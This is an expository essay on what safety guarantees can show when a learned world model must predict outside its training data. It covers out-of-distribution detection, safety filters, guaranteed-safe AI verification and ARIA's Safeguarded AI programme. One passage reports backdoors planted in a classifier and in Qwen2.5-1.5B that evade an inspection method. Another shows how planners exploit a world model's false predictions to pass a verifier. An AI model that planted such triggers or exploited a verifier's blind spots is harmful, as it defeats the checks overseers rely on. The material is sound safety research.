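Engineers often have plenty of inputs from the place where they will use a model, but no outcomes for them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that these inputs are not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy there without assumptions about how the data changed between training and deployment. Even if we know the exact distribution of inputs and labels in training and the exact distribution of inputs in deployment, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if this knowledge, together with any such assumptions, leaves a single possible distribution of labels for each input.

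If only one is left, anyone can calculate the accuracy from it. To see why two are too many, take labels 0 and 1, and let the two remaining possibilities give label 1 the probabilities *p*(*x*) and *p*′(*x*). Consider the classifier that answers 1 wherever *p*(*x*) is larger than *p*′(*x*) and 0 everywhere else. Its accuracy under the first possibility exceeds its accuracy under the second by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert p(x)-p'(x)\rvert ,$$

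averaged over deployment inputs. This is positive whenever the two possibilities differ on inputs that deployment actually produces. The available knowledge is identical in both cases, so no method can return the right accuracy in both.

The ambiguity also arises in ordinary settings. Suppose half the roads in the records are slippery, and 80% of the slippery roads and 20% of the others look shiny to a camera. In a new town, 74% of roads look shiny. If shiny and non-shiny roads are each as likely to be slippery as before, about 64% of the new roads are slippery. If slippery roads are more common, but slippery and non-slippery roads each look shiny as often as before, 90% are. A classifier that marks every road as slippery is wrong on 36% of roads in the first case and 10% in the second, and the engineers can't determine which case they are in by taking more photographs. Garg and colleagues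 make the same point with these two standard assumptions, called covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift also requires the new inputs to lie within the support of the old data, so it can't help at −5 °C.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a practical estimator. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out training examples below the threshold equals the model's error rate on those examples. The predicted error on new, unlabelled data is the share of examples below the same threshold. Across several image and text datasets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, although they acknowledge that the estimator must fail on some kinds of shift.

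Shakhovska and colleagues have since combined three signals that need no new labels: changes in the inputs, changes in which features drive the predictions, and the model's uncertainty. The combination's rank correlation with the rising error was 0.60 on the Telegram messages and 0.90 on Reddit posts about climate, though each figure comes from only a handful of periods. Such a warning could help engineers decide when to collect new labels, but it doesn't bound the error. Both datasets also drifted over months or years, not suddenly, as when a road freezes overnight.

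### Learners that may refuse to answer

A learner can get stronger guarantees if it doesn't have to answer every query. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires the option to abstain from predicting and access to the unlabelled test inputs in advance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first non-trivial guarantees for this setting. Its learner makes few errors on the test inputs, even if an adversary who knows everything about the learner chose them, and it seldom refuses inputs from the training distribution.

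This guarantee doesn't contradict the two-world argument, because it assumes that the true function belongs to a known class of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. For example, the class of rules "safe at or above *t* degrees, unsafe below" has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can label any single temperature either way, but none of them can label 10 °C safe and 20 °C unsafe.

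Suppose all recorded stops were between 5 and 30 °C and were safe, and the engineers assume that stopping is safe exactly when the temperature is at least *t*. Then *t* is at most 5. At −5 °C, a rule with *t* = 0 and a rule with *t* = −10 disagree, so a careful learner refuses to answer. At 40 °C, every remaining rule gives the answer "safe", so the learner can certify that answer even though 40 °C is outside the support of the data. But if the tar melts at 40 °C and makes the road slippery, the assumed form is false and the learner is wrong without any warning. A learner that considered every function a large neural network can represent would have to refuse at 40 °C too, because at least one of those functions fits the recorded stops and makes 40 °C unsafe.

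The theorem also guarantees few refusals only on the training distribution, so a learner that refused every query in January could still satisfy it.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a learner that can refuse a whole deployment rather than single inputs. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new distribution, and certifies a classifier for that distribution only if the examples pass a test. The results cover decision trees and halfspaces (rules that split the inputs with one flat boundary), among other classes, when the training inputs follow a bell curve or are uniform over strings of +1 and −1. Under these assumptions, unlabelled data can rule out the shifts that would make the classifier fail, but few engineers could claim that camera images satisfy them.

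### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who want a flexible network to abstain usually add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector can wrongly accept inputs outside the support. *Local Support Learning* calls the region of these inputs the excess, and training the detector doesn't limit it.

One of the paper's examples compares two candidate densities for data spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both have the value 0.9 on that interval. The first spreads the remaining 10% of its probability evenly from 2 to 6, at a density of 0.025, and the second puts it between 7 and 8, at a density of 0.1. Every possible sample has the same likelihood under both, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But a detector that accepts inputs with a density of at least 0.05 would accept only the true support if it used the first density, and would also accept everything from 7 to 8 if it used the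 second.

A designer can limit the excess by accepting only inputs within a radius *r* of some training point. Every accepted input then lies within *r* of the support, whatever the distribution. But the detector has to store many examples, and it rejects inputs in gaps that the sample hasn't filled yet. Choosing the radius also means deciding which differences matter. In the braking example, a radius of 2 °C accepts temperatures from 3 to 32 °C, while a radius of 6 °C also accepts −1 °C, when the road may be frozen.

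Another option is to estimate the density and accept inputs where the estimate is above a threshold τ. The volume of the excess is at most the total error of the density estimate divided by τ. This bound helps if the estimate approaches the true density as data accumulate, which depends on the family of densities the designer chose. *Local Support Learning* uses a detector of this type to stop language models from forgetting old skills during further training. The detector accepted about 16% of tokens from unfamiliar tasks, or 5% after smoothing over time. Even without smoothing, the models kept 96.6% of their earlier performance, so the detector was good enough for that purpose. A safety case, however, would need a bound on the harm that wrongly accepted inputs can cause.

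There are also general limits on learning to detect unfamiliar inputs. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems, then gives conditions under which detection is learnable and argues that the impossibility theorems don't apply to some practical problems. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one obstacle, since a detector can't classify the same input both ways. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two kinds of input don't overlap and the required sample size may vary with the distributions involved. It also identifies cases where detection becomes learnable if the sample size may vary in this way, and gives algorithms for them. To rely on a positive result, engineers must know that their familiar and unfamiliar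 inputs meet its conditions, which they can't learn from the familiar inputs alone.

Suppose the detector were perfect. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score for this task is

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

which involves neither the model's prediction nor its error. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets with repeated human labels, which let them estimate how much of each model's error a better model could have avoided. The ranking of the methods changed with the task, and some that came top by one criterion came bottom by another. They therefore ask researchers to state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. Their comparison required labels for the same images on which they scored the estimates, and those are exactly what is missing far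 from data.

### A safety filter that avoids the unfamiliar

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) combines several of these tools in a working robot system. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's main controller proposes and overrides any that seem dangerous. This filter predicts the consequences of an action with a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change.

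Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble to make the same predictions and used its disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. They set a threshold by conformal prediction on held-out robot trajectories and treated any predicted step with uncertainty above the threshold as a failure, like a dropped block. A learning algorithm then used the world model to estimate how close the robot would come to failure from each state, even with the best possible actions. The algorithm also learned a fallback policy, which takes over when the proposed action leads too close to failure.

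They first tested this on a simulated car whose 1,000 training trajectories never entered the unsafe region. The filter correctly recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. The threshold mattered a great deal, since raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of recognised unsafe states to 43%. Next, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

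| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

These figures come from 1,000 random starting positions. A variant that used total uncertainty, including chance, failed slightly less often (18%) but ran out of time in 28% of attempts. With a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one. The experiments are good evidence that ensemble disagreement can help a robot avoid failures outside its training data, at least in tasks like these.

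The conformal guarantee covers much less than the experiments do. With the chosen probability, a new trajectory from the training distribution will stay almost entirely below the threshold, so the filter will seldom flag familiar behaviour. A filter with an infinite threshold, which never flags anything, would also satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only this component, not a zero failure rate, and that the model may be wrong even at inputs the filter accepts as familiar. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

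### What happens after abstention

Even if the braking network correctly abstains on the frosty night, something still has to control a car moving at 25 m/s. If an obstacle is 100 m ahead, emergency braking stops the car in time in the grip world but not in the ice world. Handing control to a human driver doesn't change the friction. So abstention reduces risk only if the fallback is safe at the input that triggered it, which is another claim about what happens off the support.

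Acting early can make the claim easier to support. If the car slows down while the road is still at 6 °C, the engineers have records of how it behaves during the manoeuvre. They still need an assumption about ice to decide that 13 m/s is slow enough if the road then freezes. Parking before the temperature drops requires a weaker assumption, because a parked car on level ground depends little on friction. Some systems have no equivalent of parking. An aircraft, for example, must keep flying even when its controller may be unreliable.

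Seo and colleagues' filter has this problem because its fallback learned what is safe from the same world model. In their example, the model had no training data of a simulated car entering a dangerous region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A fallback trained on this prediction would treat the region as safe. The uncertainty threshold is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the ensemble's members disagree about the predicted step, and they can agree even where they have no information.

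### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far examine inputs, outcomes and the model's outputs. Shakhovska and colleagues claim that such tests can't replace inspecting how the model reaches its outputs. Their proof uses an input that is always zero in the test data. One model gives this input a weight of zero and another gives it a large weight. The two models produce identical outputs on the test data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. Their accuracies diverge once the input becomes nonzero in deployment. In a simulation, the first model was 82% accurate and the second was 41% accurate.

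An inspector can find the difference by calculating how strongly the output responds to each input, then comparing the result with a reference profile. Access to a model's internals therefore provides information that its test results don't. Anyone who examined the weights of the second braking network above, or ran it at −5 °C, would also readily see its frosty-night interval of 0 to 1 m.

Experiments with planted faults gave mixed results. Shakhovska and colleagues inserted a rare cue into the Telegram training messages so that the classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of popularity. With the strongest attack, adding the cue to other messages raised the share that the classifier marked as popular from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at its target, and accuracy on matching held-out data rose from 73% to 89%. The distance between the model's response profile and the reference rose from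 0.10 to 0.18, and this distance correlated with the success of the attack (*r* = 0.79). But 0.18 is still below the limit of 0.20 that the paper applies in its other experiments, so the compromised model would have passed if that limit had been applied strictly.

Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a fifth of one class contained the planted phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The inspection missed it because it measured the model's responses on clean inputs, which lacked the phrase. They report this as a limit of their method. Anyone inspecting a large network's internals still has to choose which parts to examine.

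Even a complete inspection would not establish which model is reliable in frost. Suppose the dormant input is the frost indicator, which is always zero in the summer records. The first model gives it no weight and predicts 40 m at −5 °C, while the second gives it a weight of 279 m and predicts 319 m. In Shakhovska and colleagues' construction, the first model is treated as reliable and supplies the reference profile. That is correct in the grip world, but in the ice world the second model is the reliable one, and an inspector using the same reference would reject it.

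The inspector needs a reason to think that frost should or shouldn't affect braking, and weights trained only on summer stops can't provide one. Anything the inspector calculates from those weights is a function of the data, the built-in assumptions and the random seeds, so it has the same distribution whether or not frost affects braking. With a planted phrase, the inspector does have a reason, because people know that a meaningless phrase doesn't make a message popular. That knowledge comes from outside the training data, in which the phrase and popularity were strongly correlated.

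Inspection can still improve a decision about frost. Engineers might find that the frost weight never moved from its random starting value, so nothing in the records supports the −5 °C prediction. A network with broader training might also have learned from text that ice is slippery but not use this when it predicts stopping distances. An inspector could recover that knowledge and learn something about the world from the model, but only because someone who had seen an icy road had written about it.

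## What a safety proof says when its world model is a neural network

To prove that the car won't hit anyone on the frosty night, the engineers would need to predict its braking distance at −5 °C, and their only prediction is the network's interval of 35–45 m. How much the proof guarantees depends on how large an error they allow for in that prediction and on what justifies the allowance.

### The form of the guarantee

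In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The safety specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability of getting through the night without a collision. The verifier computes or bounds this value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range, for example above 0.999.

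None of these steps involves the real road. The road matters for a further requirement, which is that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximate these effects conservatively. An overapproximation includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more. At −5 °C, a set containing stopping distances of about 40 m and about 319 m overapproximates both the grip world and the ice world, while a set containing only the first distance is adequate only in the grip world. If the set comes from a network's uncertainty estimate, meeting the requirement means the estimate must be valid at −5 °C, which the summer stops can't establish.

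The paper allows guarantees of several strengths. A verifier may prove that the policy always satisfies the specification, prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or produce an estimate that converges to such a limit as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the state space remains unchecked after a finite time. At Level 9, it proves a sound bound on the probability of failure. But this ranking measures only how thoroughly the verifier checks the policy against the model. If the model represents only roads where the tires grip, a Level 9 verifier can correctly prove that the probability of a collision in the model is zero, and the car may still crash on ice.

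### Six levels of world model

World models have their own ranking, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | What it offers for braking at −5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | No statement about winter roads that anyone could check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The network's prediction of 35–45 m |
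| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature | A check on whether ice gets enough probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A chance for experts to notice that ice is missing |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Freezing as a consequence of physics, though whether the road is wet is a separate fact |
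| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Limits on the car's own commands, but no finite stopping distance |

A neural network that predicts both the stopping distance and its own error belongs at Level 1, because the error estimate is also the output of a black box. Adding a second network to evaluate the first would leave the model at Level 1.

The Level 2 test is an improvement. It lets engineers check whether the model gives enough probability to the theory that wet roads freeze below 0 °C, and reject the model if it doesn't. This works because somebody already knew about ice and thought to check. The model could still be missing a theory that nobody proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their Bayesian approach to produce a Level 2 model, or a Level 4 one if it passes additional checks.

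A single system can mix levels of rigour, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of human behaviour. A proof about the system is then only as reliable as the weakest model it uses. If a proof that a car avoids a collision combines a verified model of the brakes with a learned model of friction, the brake model can't correct an error in the friction model at −5 °C.

Neural networks can also help with a proof without causing this problem. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes neural certificates, which are learned mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system has some property. For example, a function that falls along every path the system can take, and is lowest at a resting point, can show that the system settles there. A network may find such a function by trial and error. A small, trusted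 program then checks it against the system's equations, so nobody has to trust the network. But the check needs equations that describe the system correctly, and a network trained on summer stops doesn't supply them for frozen roads.

### Errors over a thousand steps

The paper has a short numerical example of its own. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and the engineers have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, then in the real world it does so with probability at least

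$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

The formula multiplies together the probabilities that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at every earlier step. The steps don't have to be independent, but ε must limit the probability of error at each step given that all earlier predictions were right. If ε limits only each step's overall probability of error, the limits add up instead and the guarantee is 1 − *n*ε.

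With ε = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, the first formula gives about 0.905 and the second gives 0.9. If the car makes ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. After 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the first formula gives about 0.37. To guarantee 0.999 over an hour, the engineers would need an ε of about one in 36 million.

Now suppose ten of the 1,000 steps take place on a frozen bridge, outside the support of the data. Without a bound on the model's error there, the probability of error at those steps could be as high as 1, and the guarantee becomes

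$$(1-0.0001)^{990}\times(1-1)^{10}=0 .$$

A guaranteed value of zero means that the proof no longer rules out a crash. In the grip world, the car may well still cross the bridge safely every time. If the engineers had an outside reason to limit the error to 1% per step on the bridge, the guarantee would be about 0.82. With a limit of 10% per step, it would be about 0.32, and most of the drop would come from the ten unfamiliar steps, which make up only 1% of the journey.

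A policy that seldom leaves the support weakens the guarantee less. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, the policy has at most a 0.001 probability of leaving the support within 1,000 steps. The per-step bound applies while the car stays on the support, so the probability that it stays there and the model is right throughout is at least 0.905 − 0.001 = 0.904. But ε must then also cover errors in predicting when the car will leave the support, and an error rate measured in summer doesn't limit how often the temperature falls below zero in November.

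### Plans that look safe because the model is wrong

A model's measured error rate can also understate its errors when a planner searches through its predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can accumulate as a model predicts a sequence of events, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

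For example, suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true collision risk of 5%. The model predicts this risk correctly for the 990 plans that stay close to its data. For each of the other ten, it predicts either 0% or 10%, independently and with equal probability, so its errors average zero. A random choice would pick one of these ten plans 1% of the time. A planner that picks the lowest predicted risk will choose one of them unless all ten predictions are 10%, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

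Adding a verifier doesn't help if it relies on the same model. A verifier that accepts plans with a predicted risk below 1% rejects all 990 correctly predicted plans. On average it accepts five plans, each with a true risk five times the limit. Even if 100 of the 990 plans had a true risk of 0.5%, a planner that minimizes predicted risk would still choose one with a false prediction of 0%.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related danger for the safety specification. A measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation. The same reasoning applies to the world model, since a plan can satisfy the specification in the model by exploiting a false prediction.

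Wang and colleagues distinguish between using a world model to plan, to train a policy and to evaluate one. A verifier uses it for evaluation, and they say the value of the resulting evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the system will operate. A second network trained separately on the same summer stops would meet neither requirement on a frosty night, since both networks could easily make the same mistake about ice.

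### Error bounds and the states a policy visits

Mathematicians can replace the single number ε with an error that varies from place to place. Let *e*(*s*, *a*) be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step, starting from state *s* with action *a*. For a policy that runs for *n* steps,

$$\left|P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm})-P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})\right|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

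where each average runs over the states and actions that the policy actually reaches at step *t*. Researchers in reinforcement learning call results of this type simulation lemmas. To prove it, one replaces the model's predictions with the world's behaviour one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of harm by at most the average error at that step.

Held-out data measure a different average, *ē*, taken over inputs from the training distribution. If the policy visits each state-action pair at most *C* times as often as the pair occurs in the training distribution, the sum is at most *n* × *C* × *ē*. With *ē* = 0.0001, *n* = 1,000 and *C* = 1, the bound is 0.1.

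Suppose frozen bridges make up one in 10,000 training inputs. The model could be completely wrong on every one of them and still have an average error of 0.0001. A policy that spends ten of its 1,000 steps on frozen bridges visits them 100 times as often as the training data do, so *C* is 100 and the bound becomes 10. A bound of 10 is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the training distribution produces no frozen bridges, *C* is infinite. A planner makes this worse, since it may choose its route because the model is wrong about the bridge.

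Published methods have the same dependence. Delgrange notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) that current estimates of how far a compact learned model differs from its environment often assume either a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. The data distribution changes when an agent keeps changing its policy, and an agent in an open environment can't explore every state.

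Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited, where it could earn a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts also use it, and the robot has never encountered them. Delgrange proposes error bounds that update as the robot collects data, and a verifier that marks such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected data there. The proposal is a research agenda, not yet a working system. It would prevent the mistake if the verifier could recognise that the shortcut differs from the corridor in a way that matters.

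Another family of methods, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of world models that plausibly fit the data. It accepts a new policy only if that policy does better than the old one under every model in the set. If some models predict grip on frosty roads and others predict ice, the method would reject a policy that brakes late there. But the set includes models that predict ice only if the designer's class of models allows friction to depend on temperature. Delgrange reports that these methods work for small, finite problems but need a lot of data and don't scale to general ones. Recent theorems extend them to deep networks, but without practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

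Wang and colleagues list MOPO, introduced by Yu, Thomas and colleagues in 2020, among the defences against errors in a learned model. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the estimated model error is large, which discourages the planner from exploiting doubtful predictions. Its theorem guarantees that the policy earns at least the penalised reward in the real world if the error estimate is at least as large as the true error at every state and action. In practice, the method computes this estimate from the networks' own predicted variances. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the uncertainty estimate is valid, including at inputs far from the data.

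### A proof under an assumption held at 99%

An engineer may still believe, without being certain, that the error bound holds wherever the car will go. Call this assumption *A*. The rules of probability then limit the overall risk:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{harm}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)\;\le\;P(\text{harm}\mid A)+P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose the proof shows that the risk is one in a million if *A* is true, and the engineer is 99% confident in *A*. The bound on the overall risk is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is about 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A stronger proof that gave one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%. Raising the confidence in *A* to 99.9% would cut it to about 0.1%.

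The 1% is an upper limit on the risk of a collision. If only one in 20 failures of the assumption led to a collision, the risk would be about 0.05%. But to use that lower figure, the engineers would need a separate argument about what the car does when its model is wrong.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about estimates of very unlikely catastrophes, such as a disaster caused by a particle collider. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is usually far greater and can account for most of the real uncertainty. They distinguished flaws in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. A formal proof checker almost eliminates mistakes in the calculation, but it doesn't remove flaws in the theory or the model. For braking in frost, the 99% confidence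 is itself a prior probability, which data from summer stops cannot change.

The engineers might try to establish *A* by driving a lot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and say that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles under the same operating conditions. That "probably" is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that the conditions may change, for instance if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them.

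Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that tests can't realistically establish the failure rates demanded of the most critical software, such as flight controls. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years, during which nobody could change the software or its conditions of use.

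Proofs are appealing in large part because they can reach figures that testing can't. But if the engineers know only from tests that the world model is accurate, the limit on testing also applies to their confidence in *A*, and so to the overall guarantee.

Combining components can hide another assumption of this kind, that their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that if two redundant components each fail with a probability of at most 1/*n*, and their failures are independent, they both fail with a probability of at most 1/*n*². For *n* = 1,000, that is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the components aren't independent and always fail together. The probability that both fail rises to about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the 1% case. Two obstacle detectors that learned from the same summer images could easily share a weakness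 that makes them fail together.

### Critics and replies

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have focused on the gap between the world model and the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the architecture has only "moved [the original safety problem] around a bit". Its users still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked directly on identifying the threats that concern people.

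Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism towards claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. In one of its examples, engineers had verified aspects of the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson finds it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates of failure rates.

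Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the charge that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first of their three replies is that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, develops this into the most detailed answer to the critics. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and a safety proof may need no more than that. The model's predictions must all be true, but many can be vague.

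This is a good answer to the complaint that models are always incomplete. An interval of 30–330 m for braking at −5 °C is vague, but it supports a true statement whether the road has grip or is icy. It is difficult to get a learned model to output that interval instead of 35–45 m. The essay's own example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, has this gap. The robot was trained in a simulation that represented the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but the essay acknowledges that nobody had certified a bound on its error.

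The essay adds that a runtime monitor could detect when observations differ from the model's predictions and hand control to a more cautious backup. This helps when mistakes develop slowly. On the frosty night, after half a second of braking from 25 m/s, the grip model predicts a speed of about 21 m/s, while on ice the car is still moving at 24.5 m/s. A monitor would detect the difference almost at once, but a backup controller can't change the friction, and the car would need another 306 m to stop.

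One design in the essay tries to avoid that situation by verifying, over at least two time steps, that the backup could still recover if the main controller handed over control. A short horizon makes the proof easier and gives errors less time to accumulate. But the verifier still uses the world model to decide which states the backup can recover from. With 100 m of clear road, a car at 25 m/s can recover according to the grip model but not the ice model.

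The paper's second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but a model may be accurate without anyone being able to certify that it is. An AI can also accidentally cause harm in areas that its plans don't depend on and that it models badly.

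The third reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The first claim is right, and it applies to the critics' preferred methods too, since threat modelling would miss ice if nobody thought of it. Better theory has improved safety before. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while fewer than 0.4% per decade fail today. But that theory consists of equations that engineers can read and test separately.

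The second half of the reply holds for a hand-written model, where a reviewer can find the line that sets friction to 0.8 at all temperatures and ask why. In a neural network, the same assumption is spread over the weights and training settings, and perhaps nobody made it deliberately. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how it generalises. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) observes that current world models often don't include operating assumptions or uncertainty bounds. A network at Level 1 therefore loses much of the advantage that the third reply claims.

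Some defenders of guaranteed-safe AI make narrower claims. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* offers self-driving cars as a near-term application and does not argue that the approach solves AI safety in general. As its title indicates, the proof holds only under its assumptions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concludes overall that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed.

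### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these methods through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed-safe AI paper, launched it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A second aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper.

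ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it. Recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the capabilities the team was meant to build would soon arrive anyway. He also preferred applications in information technology because their feedback loops are faster, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

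The new thesis of May 2026 came from Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director when he became a technical adviser. Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. According to the thesis, a second reason for the new direction is that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

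The agency also cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the cancellation to rapid AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. None of the agency's stated reasons concerns whether uncertainty estimates are valid far from data.

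Cybersecurity is now the main application. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It asked applicants for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and required them to state their threat models and assumptions clearly. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice listed funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

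Software avoids part of the problem with learned world models, because people wrote the rules by which programs run and a verifier can use those rules directly. In the paper's example of translating code between programming languages, the world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Ammann cites good evidence that such proofs can be worth having. In an American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

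Even then, the proof covers only the attacks the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software could be entirely correct, but they depended on the hardware behaving as described.

Ammann expects this kind of dependence to become more important as AI systems produce more of the proofs. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", according to the thesis, and people will have to audit these with particular care. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. For climate models, epidemiology and other fields where causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A verifier could then find a contradiction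 between two parts of a road model, but it could pass both a model in which the road has grip at −5 °C and one in which it is icy.

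## Assumptions about the function: form, smoothness and shape

To bound the stopping distance at −5 °C, engineers need an assumption that connects cold roads to the roads they tested. They might assume that the unknown function relating temperature to stopping distance follows a certain formula, has a slope below some limit, or only rises. Each of these assumptions rules out some possible functions. An assumption that rules out more functions gives a narrower bound, but it is also more likely to rule out the true one.

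### A known formula

The strongest assumption fixes the whole formula except for a few unknown numbers. If the stopping distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*) with the same μ everywhere, one noise-free measurement of a stop is enough to find μ, and the formula then gives the distance at any speed. Noise does little harm, because a 2% error in μ causes an error of about 2% in the distance at every speed, however far from the data.

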